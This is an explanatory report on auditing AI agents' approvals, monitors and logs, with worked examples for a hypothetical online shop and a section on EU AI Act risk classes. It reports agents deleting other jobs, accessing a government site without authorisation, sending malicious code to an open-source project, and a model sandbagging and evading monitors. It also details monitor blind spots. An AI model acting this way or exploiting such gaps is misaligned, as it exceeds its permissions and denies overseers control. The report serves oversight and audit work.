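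*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes better evidence that human approval works, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends sending reviewers test proposals that contain a serious error and are blocked before they can take effect. If reviewers approve most of these, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy states.

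The log should have separate entries for edits and refusals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some systems let reviewers change an action's arguments before approving it, so the log should record both the proposed and the approved values. The log should also show what the agent did after a refusal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

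### One action at a time or a defined batch?

Suppose the shop has to pay twelve suppliers on Friday. The manager could approve each payment as it comes up, or approve one list that gives the supplier, invoice and amount for all twelve.

When a person approves each action individually, they see the final details and can react to new information. If a supplier's bank details change an hour before a payment, the approver can question the change. Each permission is also narrow, which limits the damage if the approver makes a mistake or someone hijacks the agent.

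Yan's experiment gives some support to individual approval. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance as a standing rule for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower.

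The rules themselves accounted for few of the excessive actions that went ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the group with rules, participants had approved 133 when asked. The figures imply that about 40% of the excessive actions also went ahead in the individual-approval group, each with a person's approval on record.

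Zhao favours batches because constant requests may encourage people to approve without thinking, while an auditor can still check each action against a well-defined batch. A list also lets the manager compare items, so she might notice two invoices for the same amount from one supplier, which she could easily miss if the requests came an hour apart. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is indirect evidence that people look harder at larger proposals. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it.

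Yan's standing rules covered whole types of action, whereas Zhao has in mind a list of specific actions. None of these studies compares such a list with approving each action individually. Until one does, a list seems better for routine payments whose details the company knows in advance, because the manager makes one decision and can give it proper attention. Individual approval makes more sense for actions that are unusual or hard to reverse. Anthropic makes a similar exception by recommending that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

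For an auditor, a grant that lists all twelve payments can be as good as twelve separate grants. A grant for "all supplier payments this week" is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the manager approved any particular amount. The payment service also has to mark each item as used after paying it, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice under a valid grant.

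## How is monitoring shown to work?

If the payment service did pay an invoice twice, the shop would rely on a monitor to detect it. But a monitoring dashboard that shows no alerts for a whole day looks the same whether nothing went wrong, the monitor missed a violation, or the monitor stopped running the night before.

Normal traffic sometimes helps to show whether a monitor that raises no alerts is broken or has had nothing to flag. One of the shop's monitors flags every refund above €150. If the agent normally makes about ten refunds of that size a day, a day without alerts probably means a fault. A monitor that looks for agents sending customer lists to outsiders might have nothing to flag for a year, so a year without alerts is only weak evidence that it works.

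### Where violations drop out

A violation leads to a response only if a recorder captures it, the monitor examines and flags it, a reviewer recognises the problem, and someone acts, for example by suspending the agent. The table shows how many of 1,000 violations would pass each step at illustrative rates.

| Step | Share that gets through | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | 98% | 980 |
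| Examined | 100% | 980 |
| Flagged | 90% | 882 |
| Reviewed and recognised | 80% | 706 |
| Acted on | 95% | 670 |

The dashboard can correctly show 98% coverage even though 67% of the violations lead to action. Capturing everything would raise that share to just 68%, while improving review from 80% to 95% would raise it to about 80%.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the organisation measures each one on events that the previous step passed on. If reviewers scored 80% on obvious test cases but the monitor mostly sends them subtle ones, 67% is too high. Many organisations also examine only a sample. If an organisation examined a random quarter of the captured events and the other rates stayed the same, about 17% of violations would lead to action.

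The evaluation organisation METR has described similar weaknesses in a monitor that checks an agent's actions one by one, according to The Indian Express. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, escape detection, or reach a human reviewer who wrongly clears it.

### What share do monitors examine?

Few developers publish figures for any of these steps. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published information about their offline monitoring, which reviews agents' actions afterwards. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave sampling rates for its staff's use of its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, lists them. In the table, a completion is a reply from the model, and extended thinking means the model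 writes out its reasoning first.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking completions from common agent harnesses | Completion only | All |
| Extended-thinking completions with signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
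| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A monitor that examines 0.2% of calls can catch more than 0.2% of incidents, because many incidents involve a long series of calls. If the monitor picked calls independently at that rate, it would examine at least one call from a 500-call incident about 63% of the time. But that call might look innocent by itself, and the monitor would have only a 0.2% chance of examining a single harmful call. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

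Both companies have since widened their coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, states that the company monitors all of the model's tool-using activity for outside customers, which takes significant computing resources. These commitments improve the first two steps in the chain but don't show how much the monitors flag or what reviewers do next.

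### Is every system on the list?

A coverage figure also depends on which systems the organisation counted. An auditor can check for omissions by comparing an inventory of all AI systems in use with the list of systems the monitor covers. The inventory should draw on sources outside the monitoring team, such as model providers' invoices and the register of API keys, because the team can't list systems it doesn't know about.

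In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed its models by category and acknowledged that it did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, a version for national security users with security clearances. A fairly small minority of employees had also opted out of the monitoring of internal coding agents, in some cases because they handled user data that needed stronger privacy protection than the monitor could offer. These exceptions may be reasonable, but the denominator of any coverage figure should still include the systems and people involved.

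ai.rud.is describes an incident in such a gap. An Anthropic employee, whose AI use neither the logs nor the automated monitoring covered, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started several subordinate agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete just its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

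### Is the monitor running?

A system can be on the monitored list while its monitor is switched off. Engineers guard against this with a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends every few minutes. If the signal doesn't arrive, a separate system raises an alarm. A heartbeat shows that the monitoring program is running but not that any traffic reaches it. It's better to send a harmless test message with the ordinary traffic at regular intervals and check that the monitor flags it every time.

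Such a test would probably have shortened an eleven-month gap in monitoring at Anthropic. The company uses classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of their flags, so nothing from this traffic reached reviewers.

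Even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one exchange in 100,000 would have produced about 1,300 false alarms across 133 million exchanges, so an empty log should have been a warning. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept. That model flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. The commentary does not report how much the second model missed, so it is unclear how reassuring this result is.

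### Replaying known incidents

A monitor that is running may still be poor at recognising violations. One test is to replay a known incident by feeding its stored record to the current monitor. This uses real behaviour and takes little effort, but the monitor's developers may have adjusted it in response to that incident. They should therefore set some incidents aside for testing only.

Known incidents include only those that somebody noticed. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence that the monitor works if the employees caught only obvious cases.

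Testers can also base new tests on past incidents. After its models gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic added similar situations to its pre-release testing, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests examine the agent's behaviour, but an auditor could also use the transcripts to test a monitor.

### Seeded test events

A seeded event can test the whole chain, from logging to suspending the agent. The shop could set up a test customer and send an unapproved €180 refund through the live system, with the payment service ready to stop it before money moves. Only the auditor and one manager would know the date. If the log records the refund, the monitor flags it, and a reviewer recognises the problem and suspends the agent, every step worked for that event.

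OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with invented transcripts that contain harmful actions. Sending a transcript straight to the monitor doesn't test whether the system records what agents do, and often doesn't test the review stage. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags these transcripts but not how often they reach a person. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts. At Anthropic, a second stage filters out likely false alarms and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for manual review. If a monitor flagged 90% of test transcripts and a filter then discarded 30% of those, 63% of the test transcripts would reach a reviewer.

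GovAI wants developers to publish the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of test attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also wants the test attacks to resemble plausible real ones, because otherwise the review and escalation figures mean little.

Suppose the shop sends 60 seeded events and the monitor flags all of them. The monitor could still miss some events of that kind. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in 60 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^60. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. With no misses, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 1% would require about 300 tests. A single miss in 60 tests raises the bound to 7.7%.

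The bound applies only to events of the kind tested. A test with 60 unapproved refunds is no evidence that the monitor would flag an agent emailing out a customer list. If the shop instead sent 12 events of each of five kinds, the bound for each kind would be 22%. Sending an identical refund 60 times shows little more than sending it once, because the monitor will probably treat every copy the same way.

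Outsiders can look for weaknesses that the organisation's own tests miss. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring under controlled conditions. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they monitored their agents. With such access, an outsider can examine the monitoring itself instead of relying on a published flag rate.

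### Searching for what the monitor missed

Seeded events can test only for violations that someone thought of. To find others, a reviewer can read a random sample of the activity that the monitor didn't flag. The sample also gives an estimate of how many violations the monitor misses, but this method works badly when violations are rare.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The true rate could be higher, because this figure excludes anything the monitoring missed. If one in 10,000 unflagged items were a violation, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take more than 11 years at 50 items a week.

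Risk-based sampling makes better use of the reviewer's time than sampling from all unflagged actions. Suppose a firm's agents perform a million actions a month, including 1,000 violations, of which the monitor flags 900 and misses 100. Suppose also that 80 of the missed violations are among the 20,000 riskiest unflagged actions, such as those that send data outside the firm. A random sample of 500 from all the unflagged actions would have about a 5% chance of including a missed violation, compared with 87% for a random sample of 500 from the risky group.

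A monitor can also flag an action as risky based on how the agent reacts to a refusal. When OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website, one of them tried another route after the site denied it access. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitor should treat this sequence as a warning sign.

The firm can't apply results from the risky group to everything else. Two violations in the sample of 500 would suggest about 80 in the group of 20,000, but not 4,000 among the million actions. The firm also needs a random sample from the remaining activity, partly because its judgement of risk may be wrong. Anthropic examined some traffic much more heavily than the rest, but the serious incidents happened in traffic it sampled at only 0.2%.

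Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that engineering budgets currently determine what firms monitor and that risk should determine it instead. As an example of how to reduce the cost of monitoring, they cite Anthropic, which cut the extra computing needed for one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1%. It ran a check that needs little computing on all traffic and a more intensive one on the small share that looked risky. The second check can't catch anything that the first wrongly passes, so an auditor should test the two together.

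### What alert records reveal

Most alerts about rare violations are false, even from a good monitor. In the firm with a million actions, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces about 10,000 false alerts alongside the 900 correct ones, so only one alert in 12 is correct. Reviewers may then start to close alerts without reading them properly. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

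Anthropic used automated monitors to flag faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. People had to decide each case, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so Anthropic kept using flawed environments longer than it should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

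An auditor can use the alert records to check whether people reviewed alerts and acted on them. The records should show when each alert opened and closed, who closed it, why, and what happened next. Forty alerts closed in the same minute, or the same reason pasted into every entry, suggest that nobody read them. Some false alarms are obvious at a glance, however, so a short closing time doesn't prove carelessness. If a reviewer confirmed an alert but the agent's access didn't change, nobody may have acted on the alert.

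Having a second reviewer repeat decisions gives better evidence of quality. Suppose the shop's reviewers closed 280 alerts in March as false alarms. The auditor gives a random 50 of them to a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first decision. The second reviewer finds that four were real violations. That is 8% of the sample, and the plausible range for all 280 is about 2% to 19%. If the two reviewers often disagree, the criteria may be unclear. The auditor should also check for recurring alerts that staff always close as a "known issue", because the underlying fault may still be there.

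Developers may not have measured how well their follow-up investigations work. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its own would catch a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It expected the investigations to catch blatant cases but not necessarily subtle ones.

### A network alert at AISI

A monitor that uses a record other than the transcripts can catch violations that nobody noticed in them. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case there in July 2026. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

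On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The project's maintainer had rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

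However, the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no live monitor built for this evaluation, and it acknowledges that one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI's records contained the evidence, but nobody examined it in time. When staff later searched all 122 runs with software and expert review, they found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs.

The network monitor worked because it didn't depend on anyone reading the transcripts or understanding the agent's aims. But it first led staff to only one run, and they needed the transcripts to find the rest. Two monitors that use different records are therefore most useful together. If a second monitor led to action on a fifth of the violations that the first chain missed, the total acted on in the earlier example would rise from 67% to about 74%.

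In other cases, detection has taken from hours to months. An internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents during hacking tests took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have found the incidents. The concern is fair, since Anthropic has acknowledged that it generally checked evaluations afterwards, by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts.

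In the Australian case, the agent's unauthorised access occurred on 18 June, but the government agency Services Australia didn't learn of it until 10 September, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The detection delay was at most those 12 weeks, which include any time between OpenAI's discovery and its notice to the agency. Searching for incidents after the fact can also be expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express.

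### When test results go out of date

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Tests of monitors can become outdated in the same way. If the shop raises its alert threshold from €150 to €200, an unapproved refund of €180 no longer triggers an alert, even if the monitor caught all 60 such refunds in January.

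A new threshold has an easily predicted effect, but a new model or a reworded monitoring prompt usually doesn't. The auditor should therefore check that the agent's model and tools, and the monitor's model, prompt, threshold and filters, were the same during the test as in the period under audit. If one of them changed in March, the result of a January test covers only the weeks before the change, and the shop needs a new test for the rest.

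### How far can an auditor rely on recorded reasoning?

A new model's written reasoning can also reveal more or less than its predecessor's. Many models work through a task in writing before acting, producing text called a chain of thought. A monitor that reads this text can sometimes catch a harmful plan before it shows in the agent's actions. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described this method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

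OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra support that warning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed the model to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks.

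These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggest Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

In an OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better. But if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, it could also have flagged Astra less because less of the misbehaviour was visible in Astra's reasoning. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by publishing the monitor's miss rate for each model on the same seeded events, or by counting violations from the agents' actions alone.

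Incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. If the refund agent wrote that it knew a payment lacked approval and then made the payment, an auditor would have good evidence that the payment wasn't an accident. If the agent wrote nothing suspicious, the auditor would still need to check the grant and the payment service's log.

Training can weaken this evidence further. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' chains of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. An auditor who plans to rely on a model's recorded reasoning should ask the developer whether this happened with that model and how the developer checked.

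## How should audit findings change a system's risk classification?

Suppose the March audit finds that five refunds above €100 had no approval, that the authorisation server has lost an hour of its log, and that nobody has tested the refund monitor since its alert threshold changed. The online shop's managers must decide whether the agent is riskier than they thought. The answer depends on which risk classification they mean, because an AI system can have three, and different evidence can change each one.

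| Classification | Who decides | What it depends on | Audit evidence that can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal class under the EU AI Act | The provider, subject to challenge by regulators | The system's intended purpose | Signs that an organisation uses the system for something else |
| Risk tier | The organisation that runs the system | Possible harm, the agent's permissions and the strength of its controls | Almost any finding about the agent, its controls or its records |
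| Capability or safety threshold | The model's developer | What the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate | Test results and incidents |

A risk tier is the level of risk an organisation assigns to a system, and it determines which controls and reviews the system needs. If a shop lost all the logs for its AI agent, the agent's tier should probably rise. Its legal class would stay the same, and the developer would learn nothing new about what the model can do.

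Developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and promise stricter safeguards for models that cross them. An incident can be strong evidence that a model has such an ability, for example when agents break into a real company. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because the model may have underperformed on purpose, or the harness may have rejected its tool calls without recording them, as SWE-agent did.

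### When the log shows a different use

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a product's safety component, that needs a third-party check under the product laws in Annex I, or if its use is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

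Classification starts from a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in the information it supplies with the system. The quality of the logs therefore doesn't move a refund agent into the high-risk class or a recruitment tool out of it.

But logs can show that the description no longer fits. Suppose the shop's log shows that since May, managers have also asked the agent to rank job candidates from their applications, which is an Annex III use. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties.

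The log can prove that managers used the agent to rank candidates, but it can't prove by itself that the shop changed the agent's purpose. A written procedure for ranking candidates for every vacancy would be stronger evidence of that change than one manager's experiment. The auditor should report who used the agent this way, when and for how many applications, and leave the legal conclusion to the shop's lawyers.

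The original vendor must normally give the new provider technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, but it owes none of this if it clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The auditor should therefore read the vendor's terms alongside the log, because the shop could acquire a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

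Some systems with an Annex III use are exempt from high-risk classification because they pose no significant risk, for instance when they do only preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document why the exemption applies, and it never applies to systems that profile people. Auditors can use logs to test the provider's reasoning. If recruiters accepted a tool's ranking within seconds for almost every vacancy, it would be hard to argue that the tool did only preparatory work. Because the exemption depends on the tool's intended use, the log would be a reason to reassess it but wouldn't settle whether it applies.

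Splitting the work between agents probably wouldn't help the shop. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring multi-agent systems to be assessed end to end. If one agent summarised the applications and another scored the summaries, the auditor would need both logs. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that the draft also considers uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given a system's capabilities. The guidelines were still a draft in early September 2026. Separate guidance on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modifications was in preparation in June, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

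The July 2026 amendments added a test for safety components that also depends on facts about the system. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a system used only for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that sends lifts to busy floors would normally not be a safety component, but it would count as one if fault records showed that a crash could open the doors between floors.

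### Findings about a system that is already high-risk

Most findings don't change a system's legal class, but they can trigger duties if the system is already high-risk. Once the rules apply, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and Article 9 will require them to update their risk assessment in light of that data. A finding that a monitor missed a fifth of its test events would be relevant to both.

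Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct the fault, or withdraw, disable or recall the system. Losing logs that the Act requires could be such a fault. Poor records can therefore put a high-risk system in breach of the Act, even though they can't make a system high-risk.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. They usually have 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, but less time for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who repairs a faulty harness too soon could break this rule by destroying evidence of the fault.

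The amendments did not change Articles 9, 20 or 73. However, when the same company provides both the model and the system built on it, most reports will go to the EU's AI Office. The Commission must also publish a template for the Article 72 monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

### How an unreliable log changes the audit

Financial auditors use a formula to show how weak controls affect the amount of checking they need to do:

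audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose a serious breakdown at the shop means that at least 5% of large refunds went out without approval. Inherent risk is the chance of such a breakdown if the shop had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls would fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests would miss it. Audit risk is the chance that all three events happen together.

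The auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8 because the agent handles many refunds and customers have a reason to exaggerate. The target for audit risk is 0.05. If the approval rule appears to work well, the auditor might set control risk at 0.2. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.31.

Then the auditor learns that the approval log is unreliable. The approval rule may still have worked every day, but the evidence for that was in the log, so the auditor doesn't rely on the rule and sets control risk at 1. Detection risk must now be no higher than 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or 0.0625.

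This determines how many refunds the auditor has to check. If 5% of refunds lack approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* refunds contains no unapproved refunds is 0.95^*n*. That falls below 0.31 at 23 refunds and below 0.0625 at 55. The auditor therefore has to check more than twice as many refunds because the log is faulty, and a single unapproved refund among the 55 would prevent the auditor from drawing the planned conclusion.

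The records of the 55 refunds must also come from a reliable source, such as the bank's list, and the evidence that they were approved must come from somewhere other than the faulty log.

If no reliable source covers part of the activity, more checking won't bring audit risk down to the target. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious breakdown would leave no trace in any record the auditor can obtain, perhaps because the agent paid the refunds as store credit. Then detection risk can't fall below 0.2, and audit risk can't fall below 0.8 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.16. The auditor has to report that the evidence is insufficient.

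Auditors treat the formula as a guide, partly because nobody measured the 0.8 or the 0.2. Another auditor might reasonably choose 0.6 and 0.4. The factors also affect one another. A manager who wants to hide refunds makes a breakdown more likely, and may also weaken the controls and mislead the auditor. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has cautioned in its sampling guidance that the formula omits some relevant factors.

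The 5% result is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all the shops audited, including those that fail. Of 100 shops like this one, all with unreliable logs, about 80 would have a serious breakdown, and the auditor's sample would miss it in five. The 20 sound shops would also pass, so five of the 25 passing shops, or 20%, would have a serious breakdown. If control risk were 0.2, only 16 shops would have a breakdown. The auditor would again miss five, but 84 sound shops would also pass, so about 6% of passing shops would have a breakdown. To bring the 20% down to 5%, the auditor would have to test about 85 refunds from each shop and find them all clean before passing it.

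### From a finding to a response

The formula helps an auditor plan tests, but the shop's managers still have to decide what the agent may do in the meantime. The table lists suggested responses to five common findings.

| Finding | Risk tier | Limits on the agent | Evidence needed to lift them | Earlier decisions to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | Raise it if the breach could recur or cause serious harm | Block the affected action unless a valid grant exists | A fix for the cause, then a full period in which every action complies | Those that assumed the control worked |
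| Undecidable claim | Give the control no credit; raise the tier if the possible harm is serious | Allow only actions that an independent record covers | The missing type of record, kept for a full period | Those that treated the claim as supported |
| Lost log | Keep the tier if another record covers the gap; otherwise treat the claim as undecidable | Lower the limits until logging works again | Test events that reach both the log and a backup | Those that relied on the lost period |
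| Untested monitor | Give the monitor no credit | Add human review of the actions it should catch | Seeded test events of each kind, with the current version | Those that took a lack of alerts as good news |
| Undocumented use | Set a tier for the actual use and check the legal class | Stop that use until someone has assessed it | A written assessment, with controls for the new use | Those based on the old description, such as contracts |

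The best limit is usually one the agent can't bypass. For the unapproved press email, Zhao recommends that the mail gateway check for a grant before delivering anything. The shop's payment service could likewise check for approval before issuing refunds above €100. A missing approval would then delay the refund instead of being discovered in an audit months later. Instructing the agent to be more careful would be much weaker.

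Deadlines should reflect how much harm could occur before the repair. The shop makes about 20 refunds above €100 a day, so with a 30-day deadline for fixing the approval rule, about 600 could be processed under the faulty rule. If the payment service blocks unapproved refunds from the first day, the same deadline is reasonable. The shop should also decide in advance what happens if the team misses the deadline, such as removing the agent's access to refunds, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent.

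One successful retest may not be enough to lower a system's risk tier. Two of the gaps that Microsoft fixed in Copilot Studio's log, for example, had returned a month later. The shop should raise a tier as soon as it has good evidence of a problem, and lower it only after the control has worked for some time.

Managers can easily forget to reopen earlier decisions that relied on records an audit later finds unreliable. Suppose that in April they raised the agent's approval limit from €100 to €200 because the March log showed approvals for nearly every refund. In June an auditor finds that five employees shared the login used for those approvals. The managers should restore the €100 limit until they can decide again on better evidence. They can keep any decision based on the bank's list, because the shared login didn't affect that list.

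To do this, the shop needs a note of which records each decision relied on. It also needs to hear about faults in other companies' records, such as the gap in Copilot's audit log. A firm may have relied on that log to clear an employee of reading confidential files.

### Should missing evidence count as a failed control?

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened, and whether that gap should ever count as a violation. The main argument for counting it is that the operator controls the records. A shop, for example, can add a log or a backup much more easily than a customer can reconstruct what happened, and the customer may suffer from an unapproved action.

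A lenient rule for missing records also rewards poor logging. Suppose the shop must suspend its agent for 30 days if an auditor contradicts its claim, but for 10 days if a record is missing. The shop is better off without the record if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the record shows a breach. If the shop already knows about the breach, deleting the record saves it 20 days. Only an equal penalty removes that incentive completely.

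On the other hand, an equal penalty would punish some innocent operators, perhaps including the firm in Zhao's example that lost an hour of its log in a storage migration. The penalty could also fall hardest on firms with better evidence. The fourth email in that example was discovered only because the firm's mail gateway kept its own log. A firm without that second log would have had no discrepancy to explain.

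Operators could also respond to a strict rule by claiming less. The shop might replace "a person approves every large refund" with "we take refunds seriously", which no auditor could disprove from the records. Customers would then have fewer promises to check. The rule might also encourage firms to log everything, including personal data that no auditor needs.

Both sides have a point, but they're partly answering different questions. A missing record shouldn't settle whether a violation occurred. But the decision to let the agent keep its permissions is about future risk, so there the operator should bear the uncertainty. The auditor made this distinction by setting control risk at 1 without accusing anyone of breaking the approval rule. The shop's report can therefore call a claim undecidable and still assign the risk tier as if the control were absent.

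Deliberate deletion deserves harsher treatment than accidental loss. US federal courts make a similar distinction for electronic evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. Intent is difficult to prove, but the deletion of one problematic week from an otherwise complete log would be some evidence of it.

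To stop operators from claiming less, someone else has to set the minimum claims. A customer could write them into a contract, or a regulator could require them. The shop could still advertise in vague terms, but it would also have to show that staff had approved the refunds.

### How existing practice treats weak evidence

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations document risks they can't or won't measure. It lets them decide how much risk to accept, so two firms could follow it, find the same gap in their logs and respond differently. A newer NIST draft covers documentation for datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao points out that the draft's templates therefore have no defined field for approval steps.

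Bank supervisors have been stricter. The 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, from the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, covered the models that banks use for tasks such as estimating losses. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. The table above takes a similar approach. However, a bank can often compare a model's forecasts with what later happened, whereas an unapproved action that nobody recorded may never be discovered.

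AI developers' risk reports show that ratings change in response to evidence. Anthropic, for example, raised one after the cyber incidents in its lightly monitored traffic. But when ratings depend on known incidents, a developer that monitors less will find fewer incidents and may give itself a better rating. A risk report should therefore give, alongside its incident count, the share of activity that the monitor examined.

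In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a missing record leaves a gap in its argument. Safety cases still need independent checks, because a developer could build a persuasive one on logs that its own harness wrote. Developers could combine safety cases with audits by writing each factual step as a claim that an outsider can check against named records.

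### Finding out why an incident happened

After a serious incident, a developer that wants to lower its risk rating again needs to know whether it has removed the cause. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes a proposal that could help. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR bases its case partly on 44 incidents from its May 2026 risk report, in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, fabricated results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions.

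An investigation would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would also trace the behaviour to its cause, such as a training run that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work. Whether the fix would work matters most for the rating, because blocking one route out of a test environment doesn't justify a lower rating if the model will look for another.

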